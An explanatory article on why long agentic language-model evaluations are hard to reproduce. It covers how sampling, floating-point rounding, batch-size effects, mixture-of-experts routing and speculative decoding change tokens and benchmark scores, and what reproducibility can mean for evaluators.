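# Small numerical perturbations and the reproducibility of long agentic evaluation runs

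## What a long agent evaluation is and what reproducing it means

An agent evaluation is a test in which a language model carries out a task, such as fixing a bug in a software project or changing a customer's flight, rather than answering a question. The model gets tools, and a grader checks the result. Developers use these tests to compare models, and safety teams use them to measure how often a model behaves in unwanted ways. In a long evaluation, the model takes dozens or hundreds of steps before the grader checks its work.

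Repeating such a test with the same model, tasks and settings usually produces a different score. The difference can be as large as the gains developers report. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) warn that a published gain of two or three percentage points may be noise.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words that could continue the phrase "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for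 "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one word and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next position.

The two basic ways to pick a token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Because dividing by zero is undefined, software treats temperature 0 as greedy decoding. The random draws come from a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking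 numbers, so anyone who reuses the seed gets the same draws.

In theory, greedy decoding should give the same text every time, provided, as Jurafsky and Martin note, that the context and the probabilities are both identical. But rounding and the way servers process requests in batches can shift the probabilities very slightly between two identical requests. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, sent one prompt to the open model Qwen3-8B in several kinds of batch, always with greedy decoding. In a batch of eight identical copies, the answer diverged from the stand-alone answer at the 58th token. Later repeats of the experiment on that model showed no divergence, so the experiment shows that divergence can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

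Switching to temperature 0 (greedy decoding) to make runs more repeatable may also weaken the agent being measured. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of its tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no meaningful difference in the same setup.

### The agent loop

A model only produces text. A program called the scaffold makes it an agent by carrying out actions and passing the results back to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold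 runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

One attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the final grade, is a run, and its full record is a trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues write the trajectory of a run with K steps as

C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

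where C₁ is the opening prompt, each G is what the model generated at a step, each R is what the environment returned, and ⊕ means "followed by". The names vary from one organisation to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, for example, has "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory.

Long runs are hard to repeat because, as the formula shows, each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one. A file name that the model wrote at step 2 is still part of its input at step 200. Everything the model generates depends on everything before it, including its own earlier choices and what the tools returned. The formula stops holding in some scaffolds, such as Codex, which replaces the history with a shorter version when a conversation grows too long for the model's input. Bjarnason and colleagues avoided scaffolds of that sort. Their 60,000 trajectories contain 1.88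 million tool calls, or about 31 per run.

### From runs to a score

When a run ends, the grader scores it. On SWE-Bench-Verified, the benchmark Bjarnason and colleagues used, the agent tries to resolve one of 500 issues from real software projects, and automated tests check the repaired code. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a help desk for a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. A program checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent told the customer the necessary facts. The run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

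An evaluation pass runs the agent once on every task, and its score is the share of tasks solved. The score estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For repeated attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an unbiased formula for estimating pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k.

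If an agent attempts one task 10 times and succeeds 6 times, its estimated pass@1 is 6/10, or 0.60. For k = 2, we count pairs of attempts. The 10 attempts form 45 pairs, of which 15 have two successes, 6 have two failures, and 24 have one of each.

| Measure | What it estimates | Formula for n attempts, c successes | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | one attempt succeeds | c / n | 6/10 = 0.60 |
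| pass@2 | at least one of two succeeds | 1 − C(n−c, 2) / C(n, 2) | 39/45 ≈ 0.87 |
| pass^2 | both succeed | C(c, 2) / C(n, 2) | 15/45 ≈ 0.33 |

C(n, 2) is the number of pairs among n attempts. For other values of k, k replaces the 2, and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. Computing pass@2 as 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and pass^2 as 0.6² = 0.36 avoids the counting but gives biased estimates, as Chen and colleagues show for pass@k. The 0.6 is an estimate from ten attempts, and the square of such an estimate is too high on average, so the shortcut tends to overestimate pass^2. It tends to underestimate pass@2 because there the squared estimate is subtracted from 1.

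Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough and pass^k for agents that have to work every time. A safety evaluator can count an unwanted behaviour as a "success", so that pass@k gives the chance of seeing it at least once in k runs. If the behaviour has a 2 percent chance of appearing in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent runs is about 87 percent.

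Pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 together show how much an agent's success rate varies between tasks, which a single score hides. With its own training scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. If every task had offered the same 34.4 percent chance of success, pass@5 would have been about 88 percent and pass^5 about 0.5 percent. The agent therefore solves some tasks almost every time and many almost never. Even so, on about 37 percent of tasks on average (the difference between pass@5 and pass^5), a set of five attempts would include both successes and failures, so the result of a single attempt at those tasks depends on chance.

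### Where the noise comes in

Noise can enter a run through arithmetic, token sampling, the environment and grading. Rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on how many other requests the server is processing, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this as the main reason hosted models vary even at temperature 0. Token sampling at any temperature above 0 uses random draws, which differ between runs unless the evaluator fixes the seed. Slow networks and changed responses from outside services can alter what a tool returns. *EnvPilot* (2026) lists both, along with small fluctuations in the model's output, as possible influences on the results of an agent that completed 84, 78 and 87 of 112 software-setup tasks in three passes at temperature 0. A language model used for grading can reach different verdicts on the same trajectory. Repeated judging of unchanged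 trajectories in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points for one agent and 0.79 for another.

A deterministic grader removes only the last of these. *AgentRewind* (2026) covers 82 tasks, each graded by a deterministic program that uses no language model. It ran every task three times with each of eight combinations of model and strategy. All three runs received the same verdict on 48.8 to 90.2 percent of the tasks, depending on the combination. Both extremes came from GPT-5.4 under different strategies. High agreement does not imply good performance, since an agent that failed every task in every run would have 100 percent agreement.

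### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Whether results like these count as reproducible depends on what has to stay the same. Verma distinguishes three requirements and argues that, before starting a run, an evaluator should state which one applies and how it will be tested.

Bitwise reproducibility, the strictest kind, requires the repeated run to give exactly the same tokens, which can be checked by direct comparison. It serves people who need to retrace a particular event, such as an engineer looking for the change that introduced a bug or an auditor reconstructing an incident. Verma's list of things to hold fixed includes the exact model and prompt, the hardware, the versions of the serving software, the state of its caches, the other requests in the batch and the state of the random-number generator. Even a complete list does not guarantee identical tokens. An agent's tools must also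 return the same output, because a different time stamp in a command's output is enough to make two trajectories differ, whatever the model does.

Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to change as long as the result stays within a tolerance the evaluator set beforehand. This is the natural requirement for a company that wants to change its serving software without changing what users get. Verma tested one such change, prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when prompts begin the same way. On grade-school maths problems, it changed the text of 46.9 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers but moved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on average, well within the variation between sets of questions. Still, 1.5 percent of the answers went from right to wrong, and nearly as many went from wrong to right. The test used single answers, and accuracy may not stay as stable in agent runs,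 where a changed word can also change the next tool call.

For many purposes, it is more sensible to ask whether two results are equivalent than whether they are identical. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue that the differences that matter are those that carry into later steps, and they treat two results as equivalent if they match on every property that those steps use. For a coding agent, those properties might include tested behaviour, new dependencies and security findings. Whether two runs count as equivalent therefore depends on which properties are chosen. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in *τ-bench* can score 1 after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. Two runs can therefore have the same score even if only one followed the policy, a difference that matters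 to a safety evaluator.

Statistical reproducibility means that repeated runs give the same distribution of results, within a stated interval, even if individual runs end differently. Researchers need this level when they claim that one agent solves more tasks than another, or that a model shows some unwanted behaviour in a given share of runs. To test it, they have to repeat the evaluation, because a single pass doesn't show how much results vary between passes. A system can meet this standard while failing the other two. For example, an agent may solve the same share of a benchmark in two passes, but with different wording throughout and a different set of solved tasks.

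Weather forecasters have long dealt with similar problems. A forecasting model computes the state of the atmosphere in a long sequence of steps, each from the one before, and small errors at the start can grow. Forecasters have developed ways to say what they can still predict and how sure they are. Bjarnason and colleagues borrow the phrase "butterfly effect" for what happens after two agent runs differ by a token, but the shared phrase is little evidence that the two systems behave alike. The atmosphere changes continuously, according to known physics, while an agent picks from a finite list of tokens and its grader may reduce the whole trajectory to pass or fail. The forecasters' tools may still work for agents, but each will need to be tested.

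## Why the same input gives slightly different numbers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so if two identical requests to the same model get different answers, their logits must have differed. The usual reason is that the hardware added the same numbers in a different order, and on a computer the order of addition can change the total.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. In a decimal version with three digits, 3,450 becomes 3.45 × 10³, where 3.45 is the mantissa and 3 is the exponent. The exponent lets the format cover very large and very small numbers, but the mantissa holds only three digits, so rounding removes the rest.

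Thinking Machines uses this format to add 1,230 and 23.4. The exact sum is 1,253.4, which has five digits, so the computer keeps 1,250. Adding another 23.4 shows why the order matters:

- (1,230 + 23.4) + 23.4. The first sum rounds to 1,250. Then 1,250 + 23.4 = 1,273.4, which rounds to 1,270.
- 1,230 + (23.4 + 23.4). The bracket is exactly 46.8. Then 1,230 + 46.8 = 1,276.8, which rounds to 1,280.

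Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), even though the two are always equal in ordinary arithmetic. Neither result above is a malfunction, and repeating either calculation in the same order will give the same total.

Language models do the same thing in binary. Many run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the mantissa. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses 10 of them for the mantissa, which leaves it with a narrower range. FP32 has 32 bits, 23 of them for the mantissa. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how the three formats store 1.00012.

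| Format | Mantissa bits | Gap between 1 and the next larger number | Stored value of 1.00012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |

In BF16, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, but exactly 1 if it adds each of them to the 1 separately. In FP32 both orders give the same total. FP32 makes such errors much smaller but does not eliminate them. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders can still give totals that differ in the last bits.

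A model adds thousands of numbers at a time, and it could add them in many different orders. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, using a format more precise than FP32. This produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

### Why the order changes

Most large models run on GPUs, chips that split a calculation between many cores working in parallel. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and their results are added in that order. Some GPU programs do work this way. They use an instruction called an atomic add, which lets each core add its part to a shared total as soon as that part is ready. The hardware guarantees that every part is counted, but it doesn't guarantee the order.

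Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for inference, which means running a trained model. The forward pass, the computation that turns the input into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. Programmers either give each core a complete sum or split a sum into parts and combine them in a fixed order. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

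*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), which appeared two months later, still gives the older explanation for some of the variation, attributing it to the timing of threads. But Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, agree with Thinking Machines that the forward pass uses no atomic additions. Reruns also support Thinking Machines' explanation. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, sent 60 prompts through a small model twice in exactly the same way, and all 60 answers were identical.

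A server that receives exactly the same set of requests should return the same answers, but an individual user has no control over that set. Servers process many requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. The programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, called kernels, divide up their sums according to the batch size, so the order of addition for the same request can depend on how busy the server is.

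Thinking Machines shows the effect with a single matrix multiplication. Computing the first row of the result alone and computing it together with 2,047 other rows give answers that differ by up to 1,669, though mathematically they should be identical. The example is extreme, with terms as large as a million that mostly cancel out. Each version of the calculation gives the same answer every time it is run.

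A computation is batch-invariant if a request produces the same numbers regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. Most inference software lacks this property by default. Models that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs are also affected.

Gond and colleagues point out that the other requests in a batch normally affect the result only through the batch's size, which determines how the kernel arranges its sums. The contents of those requests make no difference, so the variation doesn't mean that text is leaking from one user's request into another's.

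### Three operations that depend on the batch

Batch size matters only for operations that add many numbers together. Thinking Machines identifies RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention as the three such operations in a standard language model.

RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token by dividing each one by the root mean square of the whole list. This requires the kernel to add up the squares of all the numbers. If the batch contains more tokens than the GPU has cores, each core can compute the full sum for each of its tokens, and going from 200 tokens to 2,000 doesn't change the order of addition. In a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may instead split each token's sum across several cores and add up their partial totals, which changes the order of addition.

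Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. Each number in the result is a sum of products. The kernel cuts the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The kernel may then also split each sum across cores, a method called split-K, where K is the length of the sum.

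Tile size can also change the result. GPUs have special instructions that multiply a whole tile at once, and instructions for different tile sizes may add the products in different orders. A large tile wastes most of its work on a small batch, so the software switches to a smaller tile. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually avoid these instructions.

The numbers change in steps because the software switches between a limited number of procedures. Khan and Kumar R varied how many tokens the model Qwen3-0.6B processed in one pass. Adding tokens enlarges the matrices much as extra requests do. Passes of two and three tokens gave identical logits, and so did passes of four, five and six. But at all 2,459 positions they checked, the logits from each of these passes differed from those produced by processing one token at a time. Adding one request to a batch may therefore change nothing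 or change every logit slightly.

Attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones. The server stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, its key and its value, in the KV cache. The sums in attention run over the whole text. While the model is writing, it handles only one new token per request, so in a small batch the kernel must divide up the cache to keep all the cores busy. It might split a cache of 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. With more requests in the batch, it needs fewer parts, which changes the order of addition. Gond and colleagues list FlashAttention-3, a standard attention kernel, as batch-invariant when this splitting is switched off.

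The result can also depend on how the server splits the request. In chunked prefill, the server processes a long prompt in several pieces. With prefix caching, it reuses cached keys and values for the start of the prompt. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that processes text in blocks of 32 tokens. A prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, the cached tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, so the kernel combines five partial sums instead of four.

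This matters for agents because agent tasks commonly reuse the cache from earlier turns (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*). Verma's main test used a Qwen model, but switching on prefix caching also changed 41.5 percent of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 30.0 percent from Mistral-7B.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

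To see how much variation this causes, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words that introduce Feynman's place of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variation came later, as those 992 answers split many more times.

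When Thinking Machines repeated the test with kernels that restore batch invariance, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence that batch effects caused the variation here. The test used only one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence about other cases.

Gond and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts by running 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, and then again with six requests arriving per second. In the 80 cases they plotted, the two answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. Rounding therefore changes a token only occasionally, when two candidates have almost equal logits. But an agent can generate many thousands of tokens in a run, so it has many more chances to diverge than a short answer does.

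### Different hardware and software

Two servers can give different results even if their batches are the same size. GPU models differ in their number of cores and in the instructions they support, so the same software may arrange its sums differently on each.

The number of GPUs also affects the result. Large models often need several, and in a common arrangement, tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a sum before they combine their results. Using four GPUs instead of two divides the sum differently. How the GPUs exchange their results can also make the numbers depend on the batch. Gond and colleagues found that one standard method, which passes partial totals around a ring, is not batch-invariant, while a tree-shaped method is batch-invariant under certain settings.

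Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type (Nvidia's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32), using greedy decoding throughout. On a set of 500 maths problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave differing answers on more than 90 percent of the problems in BF16, but on only 2.2 percent in FP32. The probabilities of the chosen tokens tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. They also varied more in small batches than in large ones. Yuan and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and suggest that small batches involve more sequential steps in which rounding errors build up, but they did not test this explanation.

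A software update or a different setting can have an effect of similar size. Verma changed only the library that computes attention, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, and the output text changed on 39 to 55 percent of prompts in three model families. Rerunning the prompts with the same library changed the text on less than 1 percent. Verma also cites a comparison of five inference engines (the programs that run a model on a server) in which one model's accuracy on grade-school maths varied by 16.6 percentage points. Rounding explains only part of that gap, because the engines also had different default settings.

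### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including the one in the Feynman test, use a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. A tiny numerical difference can change the choice when two experts are nearly tied. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training models, gives an example in which a token goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another, with the same weights. The token then passes through a different part of the model, which can change the logits far more than the original rounding error did.

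Ma and colleagues measured how often the router's choices differ between a program for running models and one for training them. They passed the same answers to 2,048 maths problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B in both. About 10 percent of the router's decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Making the training program reuse the other program's choices roughly halved the gap between their token probabilities, bringing it close to the gap for a model without experts. Routing therefore caused much of the gap. Two separate programs probably differ more than two batches on one server, so these rates are not estimates of what an ordinary user would see.

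A second weakness affects only mixture-of-experts models that limit how many tokens each expert can accept. Tokens from different requests compete for places in these models, so the contents of other people's requests affect the output by determining which experts are full. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) explains that the output is then fixed only for the batch as a whole, not for each request in it.

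There is little direct evidence on batches. In Verma's repeated batch tests, Qwen3-8B showed no divergence. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8 different texts across five kinds of batch, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, gave two. Qwen3-14B, which has no experts, also gave two. Verma did not record the routers' choices, and the models also differ in size and other ways, so the cause of the extra variation is still unknown.

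### Speculative decoding

Some servers generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it would have chosen itself. With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would give the same text with or without speculative decoding. But the checking pass handles several tokens at once, so the kernels may add numbers in a different order than they would for a single token.

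Khan and Kumar R measured the effect with Qwen3-0.6B in BF16, on 150 maths and science questions with answers of up to 128 tokens. Speculative decoding that checked four guessed tokens at a time changed 60 percent of the answers, compared with generating one token per pass. Ordinary batching with four requests changed 69 percent. The share changed by speculative decoding rose from 32 percent after 64 tokens to 60 percent after 128, so a rate measured on short answers will be too low for long ones.

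They also found that the rounding differences persist. The checking pass writes its slightly different numbers into the KV cache, and the model uses them to compute every later token. Going back to one token per pass whenever the choice was close therefore barely helped. With this precaution, 58 of 100 answers still changed, compared with 61 without it.

*Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) tested Orthrus, a related method that its developers describe as strictly lossless. Across 1,190 prompts, its output matched the original model's 45 percent of the time in BF16, 87 percent in FP16 and 100 percent in FP32. The perfect match in FP32 suggests that the method is sound and that rounding causes the differences. The match rate also varied widely with the kind of text. In BF16, 88 percent of English grammar corrections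 matched, but only 11 percent of English poems did.

The same shift appears without any guessing. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that on Apple's Metal graphics system, processing the last five tokens together instead of one by one moved the logits by up to about 0.1. All three experiments used small models or consumer hardware, and the rates on large commercial servers may differ.

### What an outside evaluator can see and control

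When someone evaluates a model through a hosted API (an interface for sending requests to the provider's servers), the provider decides the batch size, the type and number of GPUs, the software version and whether to use speculative decoding, and normally discloses none of these for an individual request. Prefix caching is a partial exception, since some providers report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache. Real services often mix several types of GPU and several software versions, according to *DiFR* (2025), so two consecutive requests may run on different kinds of machine.

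Some providers let users set a seed, but it fixes only the random draws, not the rounding. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide promises "(mostly) deterministic" outputs if the seed and all other settings stay the same. Each response also includes a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes its server configuration. OpenAI expects that to happen a few times a year and warns that answers can differ even when the fingerprints match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, describes such variation as "not uncommon". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* likewise promises only a best effort at repeatable outputs, and Anthropic warns that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

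*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes requesting thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds. Differences were sparse and concentrated at a small number of token positions, as one would expect if rounding matters only where the leading candidate tokens are nearly tied.

Some services are removing even these limited controls. Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a software library for building agents, treats Claude Opus models from version 4.7 and Sonnet models from version 5 as no longer accepting a temperature setting. Without that setting, an evaluator cannot request greedy decoding. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

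An evaluator who runs an open model on rented or owned hardware can hold most of these conditions fixed. With a hosted API, an evaluator can keep the prompt and the available settings constant, record the date and any fingerprint the API returns, and send the same request many times. The evaluator can then measure how much the answers vary in total, but not how much of the variation comes from the batch, the hardware or the software.

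## How a small numerical difference changes a token

Rounding differences are common, but they seldom change a token. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, ran five open models in batches of various sizes and compared the output with a deterministic reference, counting only positions where the two texts had matched up to that point. The next token differed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of those positions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, so a numerical difference changes the text only if it gives another token the highest logit.

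### Near ties

Suppose the leading token is ahead of the runner-up by 0.5, and a change in batch size lowers its logit by 0.01 and raises the runner-up's by 0.02. The lead shrinks to 0.47, and the model picks the same token. With a lead of only 0.02, the runner-up would have won. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. If z(a) is the logit of the leading token in one run, z(b) is the logit of a rival, and Δ is the amount by which each logit changes in the other run, the rival overtakes when

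Δ(b) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The left side is how much the two logits move relative to each other, so raising both by the same amount changes nothing. The right side is the gap between them. A near tie is a position where the two highest logits are almost equal.

Yuan and colleagues give an example from two BF16 answers to the same question. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead of "know". The gap between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here the gap shrank from about 0.125 in favour of "know" to almost zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits lay in that range, a single rounding step would explain the change.

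Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, processed 32,640 positions with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 positions, all of them among the 1,405 where the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05. Even among those 1,405, about 96 percent of the tokens stayed the same. Processing the text alone a second time changed nothing. With coarser rounding, tokens can change at larger gaps. In BF16, a fine-tuned version of a similar model changed tokens at gaps of up to 0.5.

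The size of the rounding error is a poor predictor of which answers will change. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 maths problems in BF16 and FP16, and the answers diverged on 59 of them. The error that built up through the model's 22 layers was about the same whether or not the answers diverged. But the median gap between the scores of the two best tokens was about 0.00001 at the point of divergence, compared with 5.9 at similar positions in the answers that agreed. In 30 of the diverging answers, the two best tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

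The replacement is usually the model's second most likely token. In four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, the other run's token ranked in the top two in 94 to 99 percent of cases and always in the top three. In the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 10 percent of the replacements ranked below the top 50. A tiny shift in the logits can't easily explain those cases, and their cause is unclear.

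### Four models, twelve setups, three number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes affect benchmark results by running four models on five sets of maths and coding problems. They used greedy decoding and tested each of their 12 hardware and batch setups in each of the formats BF16, FP16 and FP32. The two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, could generate up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two up to 2,048.

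The largest effects appeared on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, and the standard deviation of answer length for each question, averaged over all questions.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
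|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is a little under three questions. In the six setups that used A100 GPUs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 questions in BF16. It solved 13 every time in FP32 and with LayerCast, a method that stores the weights in BF16 but computes in FP32.

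Scores from 30 coin flips would also have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. The BF16 scores therefore varied about as much as if a coin flip had decided each question separately in each setup, although a standard deviation estimated from only 12 scores is uncertain by about a fifth. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Much of the 9.1-point figure therefore comes from the small number of questions.

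Reasoning models are more likely to be affected by small numerical differences because they write more tokens and, according to Yuan and colleagues, often have very small gaps between their two top candidates for the next token. Chu and colleagues found flip rates of 1.0 to 1.2 percent in the DeepSeek model on all three benchmarks, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the two Llama models.

Many answers can change even when the overall score barely does. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from BF16 to FP16, its accuracy on 100 maths problems rose only from 27 to 28 percent, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong. The effect depends on the model and the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, prompted in its usual chat format, scored 66 percent, and only 2 percent of its answers changed in this way.

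FP32 does not guarantee identical text. The share of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH500 answers that differed under FP32 may be higher than 2.2 percent, since an appendix table in Yuan and colleagues' paper gives 5.8 percent. On the hardest coding problems, the share was 24 percent for that model and 30 percent for the other reasoning model. All four models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

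### How the risk grows with length

A simple model shows how a small chance of a flip at each token adds up over a long run. The model was worked out for this explanation and is not a published result.

Take the two leading candidates at some position, A and B, and let g be the logit of A minus the logit of B in exact arithmetic. If g is positive, A leads. If it is negative, B leads. Rounding adds a small error, so one run computes g + e₁ and the other g + e₂. The runs pick different tokens only if these two numbers have opposite signs, which means that g must lie between −e₁ and −e₂. The width of that interval is |e₁ − e₂|. Let f be the density of g at zero, or how many positions fall within a narrow band around an exact tie, as a share of all positions per unit of gap. Let d be the average of |e₁ − e₂|. Then

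chance of a flip per token ≈ f × d

If every token carries the same independent risk, then

chance of no divergence after n tokens ≈ (1 − fd)ⁿ

In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's counts, 4.3 percent of positions had a gap below 0.05. Either token can lead, so g at these positions lies between −0.05 and 0.05, a band 0.1 wide. Dividing 0.043 by 0.1 gives an f of about 0.4. An illustrative d of 0.01 then gives a flip rate of 0.4 percent, within the range that Chu and colleagues measured in BF16. For the other formats, the table uses smaller values of d, in line with the perturbations that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, which were 8 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16 and about 6,900 times smaller in FP32.

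| Format | Flip rate per token | Still identical after 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.4% | 1.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| FP16 | 0.05% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| FP32 | 0.00006% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94% |

At the BF16 rate, half of all pairs of runs would diverge within about 170 tokens.

The model predicts that the number of flips falls in proportion to d, which agrees well with the data. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Scaled from the BF16 count, the predictions are 40 for FP16 and 0.05 for FP32. For Yuan and colleagues' two reasoning models, the first divergence came roughly five to ten times later in FP16 than in BF16, and the predicted factor is eight.

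The Feynman test also fits. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common made up 7.8 percent of the answers, so the chance that two randomly chosen answers match is between 1.3 and 7.8 percent. Over 1,000 tokens, this corresponds to a flip rate of 0.26 to 0.44 percent per token.

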